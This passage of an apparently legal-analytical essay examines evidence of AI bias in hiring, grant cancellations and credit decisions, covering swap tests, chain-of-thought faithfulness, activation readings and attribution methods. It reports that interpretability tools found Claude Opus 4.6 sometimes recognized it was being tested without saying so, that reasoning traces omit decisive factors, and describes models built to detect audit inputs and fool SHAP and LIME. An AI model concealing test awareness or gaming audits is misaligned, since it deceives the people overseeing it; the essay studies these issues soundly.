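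The method would miss some proxies. Suppose the warehouse company's model inferred from the applicant's two-year employment gap that she was a woman and marked her down for that. Neutralizing the marker for sex should then raise her score. But if the model had learned from biased managers to penalize gaps without inferring sex, the edit would not change her score, even though the harm to women would be the same.

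Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also study activations, translating them into ordinary language in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a model together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions can reveal what the model has inferred about a user from context, including the user's sex. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they also indicated that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested but didn't say so, a finding the researchers checked with other methods.

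Such a description is still text that a language model generated. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful or easily interpreted descriptions. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor models in production but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defense. Anthropic has also found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and its interpretability team has shifted toward work that can improve safety within 18 months.

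Even an accurate reading showing that a model's activations register an applicant's sex does not prove that her sex affected the decision. A manager who interviews her notices her sex too, and a model may need the information just to use the right pronouns. To show that the trait mattered, an expert would have to edit the activations and run the application again, as Karvonen and Marks did. A clumsy edit can break the model, though. When they tried deleting the marker for the trait, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

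Getting access to the activations is another obstacle. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet normally sees only the text the model produces, so the activations would have to come from the developer, which may not be a party to the lawsuit.

### What each kind of evidence can show about one decision

Suppose a language model rejected the warehouse applicant, and the company kept everything needed to run her application again. Her lawyer could collect four kinds of evidence:

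| Evidence | What it can show about her rejection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | Whether a man's name would have changed the result, or how much her own name raised the risk of rejection | It misses bias that works through other facts, such as the employment gap |
| Chain of thought | Which factors the model wrote about before it answered | It can omit a factor that decided the result |
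| Later explanation | What reason the company gave her | The model may have produced it without any connection to the decision |
| Internal reading | Whether the model registered her sex and, after an edit and a rerun, whether that changed the result | It requires access to the model's activations, and the reading may be wrong |

The swap test is the best place to start because it measures cause directly and needs no access to the model's internals. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the test shows whether her name was a but-for cause of the rejection. If the answers vary, the test measures how much her name changed the risk of rejection, and the saved random numbers from the original run matter.

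A chain of thought can help her much more than it can help the company. If it includes a statement that the crew would work better under a man, that is strong evidence for her, although her lawyer should still run a swap test to check that the remark made a difference. If it doesn't mention sex, that is almost no evidence for the company. In Karvonen and Marks's closest test, the reasoning mentioned race or sex in none of 63 cases, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. A biased model of that kind would therefore omit them at least 95% of the time, and an unbiased model might always omit them. A judge who thought the chance of bias was 50% before reading a chain of thought that didn't mention sex should still put it at about 49% afterwards.

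An internal reading is most useful when the swap test shows no effect but the lawyer suspects a proxy. If neutralizing the model's internal marker for sex turns the rejection into an interview, with the applicant's name unchanged, the model was probably inferring her sex from something else in the file. If she is still rejected, the company is not cleared, because the model may penalize the employment gap directly.

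The later explanation is the weakest of the four as evidence of what the model did, but it is usually the only one an applicant has before she sues. It still commits the company to a claim she can test by rerunning her application.

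## The humanities grants and Autofit rulings: reasons written by ChatGPT

An explanation that a language model writes on request can be strong evidence against the people who use it, even though it is weak evidence of what caused the model's output. In 2026, two American judges ruled on explanations that people had asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to write for them, and in both cases the text helped the other side win.

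The first ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), came from a federal trial court in New York. The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that funds work by scholars, writers and institutions such as museums. In early April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders sued.

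### How officials used ChatGPT to choose grants

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. The agency's staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office the President had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grants or judging humanities projects.

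Fox first searched the grant descriptions for keywords from a list of "Detection Codes" that included "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Equality", "Melting Pot" and "Gay", and he sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for a DEI connection in grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". For each one, he pasted in a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and included a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

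| Project | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction | Yes, because it explored an event that affected Black civil rights |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes, because it recognized those veterans' contributions |
| War-themed reading groups for veterans and others in West Texas | No, because it focused on veterans |
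| Digitizing old radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts | Yes, because sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | Yes, because it contributed to understanding Roman history and law |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | Yes, with a summary of the project and the tag "#DEI" |

Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that he and Cavanaugh used to pick grants for cancellation. The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He told Fox that a grant should continue if its explanation revealed no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, putting about 1,477 grants on their cancellation lists and sparing only about 40 from the Biden years. DOGE staff then sent the termination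 letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

In the letters, the agency told grant holders that it was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda, without mentioning DEI. When the lawsuits began, the government handed over 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. The judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more. Until then, the grant holders had little more evidence of the reasons than a job applicant who has only a polite rejection letter.

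### What the answers proved about the officials

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs at summary judgment on May 7, 2026. She permanently barred the government from giving any effect to the terminations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. One of her grounds, that Congress had given DOGE no authority over these grants, did not depend on motive. The other two were free speech and equal protection, and she used the ChatGPT answers differently for each.

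The government does not have to pay for anyone's speech, but if it sets up a program to support private expression, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the viewpoint. The plaintiffs therefore had to show why the officials ended the grants. McMahon found the reason in how the officials had worked. Fox asked only about DEI. The spreadsheets had columns headed "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale". Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep.

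The government hardly disputed this. It said in one filing that it had ended grants because of their "perceived relation to DEI", and its main defense was that it may choose what to subsidize. McMahon replied that the earlier cases on that point involved limits that Congress had written into a spending program. Congress had put no such limit on this program and had told the agency to support work on minority and tribal cultures, among other things.

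The free speech claim depended on what the officials thought they were suppressing, so ChatGPT's answers did not have to be correct. An absurd answer, such as one treating a recording of the Boston Pops as an argument for diversity, was as useful to the plaintiffs as a sensible one. By McMahon's count, the officials ended 1,057 grants because of a DEI label. Unlike plaintiffs who argue pretext, these plaintiffs wanted the judge to accept the officials' internal reason as sincere, because it was itself unlawful.

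McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted grounds for cancellation, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but she had no test of it. A simpler explanation is that the question asked whether a project related to DEI "at all", and almost any project about history or culture does. An expert could distinguish between the two explanations by running the same descriptions with a stricter question, such as whether promoting DEI was the project's main aim. The result would not have changed the free speech ruling, because Fox chose the question.

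### Why blaming the software failed

The government argued that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, who excused her behavior by saying, "The devil made me do it." She also pointed out that DOGE had selected the tool, written the question, set the criterion and acted on the results. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She added that courts punish lawyers who file briefs containing case citations invented by AI, and do not let them blame the software.

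This settles who is responsible for the text, but it does not by itself show what that person was thinking. If Fox had pasted in a thousand answers without reading them, he would have ended a grant because its answer began with "Yes", and the phrase "Black civil rights" in that answer could not have been his reason.

Fox's testimony closed most of this gap. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked him about the Colfax Massacre documentary, he said he agreed with ChatGPT's answer because the film was "focused on a singular race". He also defended the label on a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis had used as slave labor, saying it was "specifically focused on Jewish cultures" and on women's voices. A lawyer cannot cross-examine a language model, but can ask the person who relied on its answer whether he agrees with it. Testimony given a year later may not match what Fox thought at the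 time. He had a reason to defend the labels once he had acted on them, although these answers did not help his side.

### Sorting by race, religion and sex

McMahon listed three ways a government can violate equal protection: it can expressly classify people by race, apply a neutral policy in a discriminatory way, or adopt, for a discriminatory purpose, a neutral policy that has unequal effects. The third requires evidence of the *Arlington Heights* kind. She put the grants case in the first category, where the officials' motives make no difference, so she did not need to find a hostile motive.

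A government that classifies by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion must show that the classification was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The test for sex and sexual orientation is somewhat easier to meet. The government denied that it had classified anyone and said it was rewarding merit, ending preferential treatment and cutting waste. McMahon answered that a project's focus on Black or Jewish history does not show whether it has merit or wastes money, and that nobody at DOGE had compared the projects' merits. She held that the terminations would fail even the most lenient constitutional test.

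In the free speech holding, the violation was the officials' purpose, which the spreadsheet helped to prove. The spreadsheet was also evidence for the equal protection holding, but there the violation was the sorting itself, whatever its purpose, as in *Johnson Controls*.

The keyword list fits this reasoning well, because Fox chose the words himself. ChatGPT's answers fit it less well, because Fox asked about DEI, and race, religion and sex appeared only in ChatGPT's explanations. McMahon wrote that hundreds of these explanations made it clear that ChatGPT had answered "Yes" solely because of a protected trait. She then held that the officials had made those classifications their own.

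The first of those two steps takes ChatGPT's explanations at face value, and the hiring experiments give good reason not to. Fox also required the "Yes" or "No" to come first, which adds to the doubt because ChatGPT had already answered when it wrote each explanation.

The two veterans' projects are better evidence because they come close to a swap test. McMahon pointed out that both concerned veterans and that ChatGPT flagged only the one about Chinese Americans. But one project discussed the veterans' own service and the other involved reading literature about war, so the projects differed in more than ethnicity. A proper test would have been to submit the flagged description many times, with and without the words "Chinese American". The plaintiffs did not need this test because Fox had endorsed the racial explanations himself.

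Another difficulty with this holding is that Fox and Cavanaugh sorted projects by subject, not grant holders by race. A white historian of slavery could lose her grant for the same reason as a Black one. McMahon treated sorting by racial subject as a racial classification, but another judge might disagree. The free speech holding avoids this problem because the Constitution protects what a project expresses regardless of who works on it. Other courts do not have to follow either holding, because this is a trial court's decision.

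### A firing after a conversation about pay

In the second ruling, *Autofit Inc.* (Steckler, 2026), ChatGPT had no part in the decision. Autofit, which sells car body parts, hired Daniela Melendez in Houston in September 2024 as an administrative assistant at $22 an hour and started her in sales. On her second or third day, a colleague named Gabby quietly asked what she earned. Gabby had never earned that much in her nine years there. She looked up the advertisement for Melendez's job and went to see Elham Emadi, the executive in charge of personnel. When she came back, she said she had asked about the job and learned that she did not qualify. Autofit fired Melendez on October 19, about three weeks after she started.

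The company's account of why it did so kept changing:

| Date | Source | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Esperanza Guevara, Emadi's assistant, speaking to Melendez | Someone else had filled the position, and Melendez's work was good |
| November 2024 | Guevara, writing to the state unemployment agency | Melendez had breached confidentiality, shared pay details and worked badly with others |
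| July 2025 | Guevara's sworn statement | "Pay details" meant other employees' sales or commissions |
| August 2025 | The company's written position | Melendez had stolen sales from two colleagues |
| March 2026 | Guevara's testimony | ChatGPT had rephrased her notes for the unemployment agency |

"Stealing" a sale meant entering a colleague's order under one's own name and taking the credit for it.

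Guevara's statement to the Texas Workforce Commission was the most damaging. A Commission official read it to Melendez over the phone, which is how she learned that the company had held a conversation about pay against her. She asked whether talking about pay was illegal, then filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the federal law on unions and other collective action by employees. The Commission granted her unemployment benefits.

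### Why the judge did not believe the ChatGPT account

Guevara testified that she wanted the statement to sound professional. She typed what she knew into the free version of ChatGPT and pasted the result into the form. She could not recall whether she had read it thoroughly. She kept no record of the exchange and told nobody about it until she was preparing to testify.

Judge Sharon Levinson Steckler, an administrative law judge at the Board, did not believe that ChatGPT had added the reference to pay without Guevara's help. In her July 2025 statement, Guevara had explained what the phrase about pay meant and had not disowned it. She had also sworn that she did not coordinate the response with Justin Shih, the acting sales manager, but at the hearing she said she had asked him what happened. The company had never disciplined her for using ChatGPT, although it claimed to value trust above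 all. If ChatGPT had added the passage, Guevara could have noticed the mistake and deleted it.

Steckler gave another, weaker reason. She asked why ChatGPT, if it was inventing an example of sensitive information, would choose pay and not something like trade secrets. Her description of the software came mainly from a 2023 article in a South Carolina legal magazine, which praised its ability to summarize and paraphrase. But language models often add plausible details when they rewrite a note. Guevara said she had typed that Melendez stole sales and shared sensitive information. Sales at Autofit earned commissions, which are a form of pay, so a sentence about sharing pay details is not surprising.

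If Guevara had saved her notes, an expert could have tested her story by giving them to the same version of ChatGPT 100 times and counting how many answers mentioned pay. If 30 did, her account would have been quite believable. If none did, it would have been very hard to accept. Without the notes, the judge had only the word of a witness who had already given a different explanation under oath.

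The company also argued that the statement was unreliable because Guevara had relied on secondhand information and ChatGPT and had not herself decided to fire Melendez. Steckler treated this as a question of agency, meaning whether Guevara had authority to speak for Autofit. Guevara had fired Melendez on Emadi's instructions, and the chief financial officer had told her to answer the Commission. The statement was therefore Autofit's own admission, and Steckler counted it as direct evidence that the company knew about the conversation and held it against Melendez.

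Even so, Emadi, who decided to fire Melendez, had written none of the statement giving the reason. Steckler found that Guevara had discussed Melendez with Emadi and Shih, so Guevara was in a position to know the reason. Emadi attended the whole hearing as the company's representative, but the company did not call her to explain her decision. Steckler inferred that her testimony would have hurt the company's case.

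### The labor-law test for motive

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay and conditions, whereas Title VII prohibits discrimination based on traits such as race. A conversation about wages counts as acting together, even between two people. As under Title VII, whether a firing violates the Act usually depends on why the employer acted.

The Board uses the test from its 1980 decision in *Wright Line*. Its lawyers must show that the employee took part in protected activity, that the employer knew, and that hostility to the activity was a substantial or motivating factor in the firing. The employer can then defeat the claim by proving that it would have fired her anyway. The Supreme Court approved the test in 1983, and the plurality in *Price Waterhouse* later borrowed from that decision. Proving that the firing would have happened anyway is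 still a complete defense before the Board, though it has not been one in Title VII cases since 1991.

Autofit said it would have fired Melendez for stealing sales. There was evidence that she had entered a colleague's sale under her own name on October 4, a week after she started. But managers usually sorted out such disputes without firing anyone. Five days after the incident, Shih told Emadi that Melendez's sales performance was "fine" and that she needed more time, although he also had doubts about her attitude. Autofit also relied on a second stolen sale, but Shih had not mentioned it in his sworn statement of July 2025, and the colleague who supposedly lost the sale never got the credit back. Steckler concluded that Shih had discovered it only after making his statement, so it could not have been a reason for firing her in October 2024.

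She treated the changing explanations as evidence of pretext, as courts do under *McDonnell Douglas*, so the text that Guevara attributed to ChatGPT strengthened the case against Autofit. She also found that the company's defenses would have failed even without the statement to the Commission.

Steckler also reached the same result under a rule that does not require proof of hostility. Under *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), an employer that punishes someone for supposed misconduct during protected activity can break the law even if it acted in good faith. Guevara had described sharing pay details as the misconduct, and talking about pay is not misconduct. This resembles the equal protection holding in the grants case. Once an organization has put a forbidden ground in writing and acted on it, a judge may not need to ask about the motive behind it.

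The decision, dated August 10, 2026, recommends that Autofit give Melendez her job back and pay her for lost earnings. An administrative law judge's order is only a recommendation to the Board, which adopts it if neither side files objections, called exceptions.

### Choosing and wording

The two cases put ChatGPT at different points in the decision:

| | Humanities grants | Autofit |
|---|---|---|
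| ChatGPT's role | It labeled grants and explained the labels before the officials acted | According to Guevara, it worded a reason two weeks after the firing |
| Record of the prompt | The exact question and the answers | None |
| Person who used the text | Fox, in lists of grants to cancel | Guevara, in a statement to a state agency |
| Link to a human motive | Fox's question, and his testimony that he agreed with the answers | Guevara's part in discussions with Emadi, and Emadi's failure to testify |

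Emadi had made her decision before anyone opened ChatGPT, so no test of the software could show why Melendez lost her job. In the grants case, a rerun could at least show what led ChatGPT to answer "Yes", but it could not show that a particular grant holder lost her money because of that answer, since officials also canceled most of the grants without a DEI label. About 420 of the 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists had no such label, and only about 40 grants survived. On those rough figures, a grant without the label had about a 91% chance of cancellation.

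Even if the plaintiffs had needed to prove that the label was a but-for cause, the government would have gained little by arguing that most of them would have lost their grants anyway. The officials ended the unlabeled grants because they dated from the Biden administration. McMahon held that this reason was also unlawful because it penalized political association, so it could not support a same-decision defense.

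### How generated text becomes evidence

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for statements by the opposing party, including those it has adopted as its own and those its employees made about matters within the scope of their jobs. The side offering such a statement does not have to show that it is reliable.

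Generated text can be admitted as evidence in this way once a person has used it. If the warehouse company sent the rejection letter as its own explanation, it cannot keep the letter out of evidence by pointing out that a model drafted it. It can still tell the jury that nobody checked the letter and that the letter deserves little weight. Sometimes hearsay is not an issue. The plaintiffs in the grants case offered the answer about the Boston Pops to prove that Fox had acted on it, not to prove that the concerts promoted equity.

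The analysis is different when someone offers a model's output as proof of how the model works, or of some other fact. The hearsay rule is about statements by people, and no person behind the output can be put under oath. Courts should instead ask whether the process that produced the output gives accurate results. If an expert relies on the output, Rule 702 already requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. A party that offers the output without an expert might avoid that scrutiny.

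A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. The draft would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if an expert's testimony on the same matter would have to meet them. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. Under the usual timetable for federal rule changes, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

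The draft would burden the company more than the applicant in the warehouse case. The applicant can offer the letter as the company's own statement, so she does not need to show that the model's explanation was reliable. If the company offers the same explanation to prove that leadership experience was the actual reason for the decision, it is relying on the model's output and would have to show that the model's explanations match the model's decisions. The hiring experiments suggest that this would be difficult. The applicant would introduce her swap test through an expert, whose testimony Rule 702 already governs.

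She could have trouble, however, if a remark about the crew working better under a man appeared in an internal log of the model's chain of thought that nobody at the company had read. The company would not obviously have adopted the remark, so it might count as machine output, and she might then need evidence that the model's written reasoning is reliable. She could reply that the company chose the model and acted on its answer, which is close to what McMahon held about DOGE. But McMahon was writing about answers that an official had copied into his own spreadsheets and defended under oath.

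### When nobody held the motive

Both judges could connect ChatGPT's text to a person who had an unlawful reason. Fox was looking for DEI projects to cancel before he opened ChatGPT, and Steckler found that Emadi had already fired Melendez over the conversation about pay. Neither judge had to decide what happens when the people involved had no unlawful motive and the bias came from the model.

In the warehouse case, the company might ask the model which applicants suit the job. The model rejects the woman and writes that she lacks leadership experience, and the manager copies that sentence into his letter. Under McMahon's reasoning, both the rejection and the sentence are attributed to the company, but the sentence does not mention sex. If her lawyer questions the manager, he will truthfully say that he thinks leadership matters and that he never considered her sex. Even if a swap test shows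 that the model would have accepted a man with the same file, the reason the company adopted for this biased result is still neutral.

McMahon wrote that when the government adopts AI-generated "classifications" in its official actions, they become the government's own. That could mean the classifications the model states, in which case the warehouse company adopted only a view about leadership. It could also mean the distinctions the model actually draws. In that case, a company using a model that marks women down has adopted a rule against women, and the company's motive is as irrelevant as the employer's was in *Johnson Controls*. The two readings gave the same answer in the grants case because ChatGPT had written race, religion and sex into its explanations.

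The first reading is the safer prediction. McMahon noted that Fox had done nothing to make sure ChatGPT would not discriminate by race, but she mentioned this alongside his copying of the answers and did not hold that a failure to check would be enough by itself. A company that never tested its model also knows less than Workday allegedly did, and the intent claims against Workday failed.

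## Credit denials: a law that requires accurate reasons

Title VII does not require an employer to tell a rejected applicant why it turned her down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal statute on discrimination in lending, gives rejected credit applicants a right to the lender's reasons. If a bank refuses the warehouse applicant a car loan, it must either send her its reasons or tell her that she has a right to them, according to the Federal Reserve Board's (2011) summary of the statute. Lawyers call the bank's letter an adverse action notice.

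In an employment case, a false reason is only evidence of discrimination, and *Hicks* allows a judge who disbelieves the employer to rule in its favor anyway. But a lender that gives a false reason for denying credit breaks the law whatever its motive, although the law excuses some clerical errors.

### Why Congress required reasons

The 1974 statute covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds, along with the duty to give reasons. The Senate committee that considered the amendments expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to learn what was wrong with their credit, and to be able to correct a lender that had relied on bad information. This second purpose is separate from preventing discrimination, but it is the better argument for accuracy,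 because an applicant who is given the wrong reason will try to fix something that did not cause the denial.

The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes. The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not score enough points, much as the State Department in *Figueroa* could not just say that other candidates had ranked higher. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that marks an applicant down for the age of her car must tell her so, even if she cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

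The commentary also covers decisions that combine software and people. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes and a loan officer then rejects her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If a borderline score leads to a human review and a rejection, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. A lender therefore cannot present a rejection by software as a loan officer's judgment.

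But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" is enough. The commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Her notice could comply fully without revealing that her two-year employment gap led to the denial, let alone that the gap might be a proxy for her sex.

### Getting reasons from a score

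Suppose the bank uses a simple scorecard with three factors and a pass mark of 100, and the applicant scores 80. The commentary accepts two methods of choosing the reasons. The bank can compare her points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These are invented figures:

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Her shortfall | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall |
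|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 15 | 30 | 15 | 33 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 35 | 10 | 47 | 22 |
| Payment history | 40 | 36 | None | 40 | None |
| Total | 80 | 101 | | 120 | |

The first method makes length of employment the top reason, and the second makes it debt. The bank could list both here, but with 30 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of method could determine whether a factor appears on the notice.

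Both answers are accurate. One describes what separates her from people who barely got a loan, and the other describes what separates her from the average applicant. Neither quite answers the *Bostock* question of what would have changed the outcome. With the average applicant's points for employment, she would score 98 and still fail, but with the average applicant's points for debt, she would score 102 and pass. With the points of someone who just passed for either employment or debt alone, she would still fail. A "principal reason" under Regulation B is therefore not necessarily a but-for cause.

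A bank cannot read the points off a complex model in this way, because the effect of one factor may depend on the others. Instead, it runs a second calculation, called an attribution method, which gives each input a share of the difference between her score and some comparison score. One common method, SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it.

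Suppose the comparison score is 100. Short employment alone would lower it to 90, heavy debt alone would lower it to 96, and the two together would lower it to 70. If the software adds short employment first, employment accounts for 10 of the lost points and debt for 20. If it adds debt first, debt accounts for 4 and employment for 26. SHAP averages the two orders, so employment gets 18 points and debt gets 12, which add up to the full 30. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so the software uses shortcuts. The bank then converts the largest negative shares into standard phrases called reason codes, such as "length of employment", and prints them on the notice.

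On a simple scorecard, SHAP reproduces the shortfalls in the table. Somebody still has to choose the comparison group, so the extra mathematics does not determine which reason comes first.

### The objection that the reasons come afterwards

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that such explanations are "insincere-by-design". Software produces them after the decision, other explanations would fit equally well, and they may not give the reasons the model actually relied on. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, reviewing the article for Jotwell, thinks this gap between the explanation and the model is unavoidable, because people want an explanation when the model is too complicated to understand, and any explanation simple enough to help them must leave something out.

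An applicant who acts on a merely plausible reason may pay off her debt and be denied again. Applicants who compare their notices may find that the lender seems to have applied different rules to each. And an innocent explanation cannot show that a model is free of racial bias. Babic and Cohen would rather lawmakers consider interpretable models, such as short decision trees and formulas that add up points, and accept openly that these are sometimes less accurate.

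The main reply is that a bank can test an attribution against the model. It can lengthen the employment record in the applicant's file, leave the rest unchanged and run the model again. If the score hardly moves, employment was not a principal reason. The change in score will not always equal the points that the attribution assigned. In the example above, removing the short employment raises her score by 26 points, from 70 to 96, although SHAP attributed only 18 points to employment. But the test would expose a reason that had no connection with the decision. An attribution is also calculated from the model's own scores, unlike an explanation that a language model writes on request.

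This reply addresses insincerity better than it addresses rival explanations. Reruns would confirm that both factors in the table mattered, but not show which belongs first. Interpretable models don't solve that problem either, since the scorecard in the table is about as interpretable as a model can be and the two official methods still gave different results for it. The CFPB could remove much of the difference by requiring every lender to use the same comparison group.

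In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could also defeat SHAP and a similar method called LIME. Both methods run a model on many altered files, some of which look unlike any real application. The researchers built models that detected these unrealistic files. The models used a trait such as race or sex to decide real applications but a harmless factor to decide the unrealistic files, so the explanations pointed to the harmless factor. This worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

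In 2021, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that the 2020 trick was harder to carry out when the altered files were more realistic. A swap test would probably catch it, since a real application with only the sex changed still looks real. In 2023, Laberge and colleagues cut the apparent influence of a sensitive trait by up to 90% by choosing a misleading comparison group, without changing the model. This is a good reason not to let a lender choose the comparison group for its own audit.

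### The Earnest settlement

A lender can send out false reasons without any such trickery. Massachusetts accused Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, of doing this, and announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

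The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office gives the details in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation. Earnest's first model for refinancing was a scorecard whose factors and weights people had chosen. Until September 2017, one factor was the average loan default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The state alleged that this factor penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card until June 2023. A later model, for new student loans, was designed at least partly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions, which the state considered arbitrary.

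The allegations about the notices concerned how Earnest chose the reasons it gave. When employees rejected an application by hand, they chose between one and three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors, such as the college's default rate or its rank, even though the models used them. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model didn't produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the application had been rejected, without being able to see how the scoring model had reached its decision.

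According to a note to Regulation B's sample forms, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, a lender does not comply by checking a listed reason for denial if that reason was not a factor it actually used.

These notices could be unlawful even if nobody at Earnest was hiding anything. The menu could also conceal discrimination without its designers intending it. If an applicant's college had counted against her, her notice might not mention education, and she would have no reason to ask whether the college was a proxy for her race.

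The early scorecard also shows a limit of interpretable models. Anyone at Earnest with access to it could have seen that the college's default rate affected the score, but an employee choosing from an incomplete menu of reasons still could not report it.

Earnest agreed to stop using college default rates and rankings, to drop the green-card rule and to test its models every year. For its notices, it must adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and that someone can check the accuracy of each reason it gives. It must also record each model's settings and dates of use, and the inputs and prediction for every application. An expert would need these records to rerun a rejected application, and plaintiffs in hiring cases usually have to hope that the employer kept such records. After a first compliance review, Earnest must report to the state annually for three years.

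### The rules in late 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars explaining how these duties apply to algorithms, but it withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The 2022 circular had warned that a lender could not excuse a defective notice by arguing that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The 2023 circular concerned the proper use of the sample forms. On the same day, the agency also withdrew a circular on scores that outside companies compile about workers and job applicants.

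The withdrawal had a limited effect because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, and the requirement of accuracy comes from Regulation B and its commentary. None of these makes an exception for models that the lender does not understand. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the agency withdrew 67 documents at once, mainly because it no longer wanted to issue guidance, and did not question their content or conclusions.

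The CFPB made bigger changes to Regulation B in 2026. According to the summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on April 22 removed the "effects test", which had allowed disparate impact claims, and stated that the statute does not recognize such claims. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programs for disadvantaged groups. The summary mentions no change to adverse action notices. A second rule, issued on May 1, dropped the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. A business owner can still learn why a lender refused her, but researchers will find it harder to check whether lenders give different reasons to different groups.

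The agency had never before said that the statute excludes disparate impact claims, and it adopted the April rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21. Fair-housing groups and two companies had already sued in Washington, D.C., but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will run until January 12, 2027, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may well side with the agency, because the statute lacks the wording that usually supports impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit in Boston's federal court district on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over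 Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

If Massachusetts brought the Earnest case today, its federal claim about college default rates would be much weaker, because it depended on the rates' unequal effect. Its claim about inaccurate notices would be as strong as before. The state also accused Earnest of violating Massachusetts consumer protection law, which the CFPB cannot rewrite. But a lender can now reduce its federal risk by disclosing the factors it uses. If it uses a college's default rate and lists that factor on the notice, the notice is accurate, and under the revised regulation the applicant would have to prove that the lender chose the factor because of race.

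That applicant learns from the notice which factor to investigate before she files a lawsuit, whereas Derek Mobley had to guess what Workday's software had used. The notice does not show how the lender treated other people with the same factor, or why the lender adopted it.

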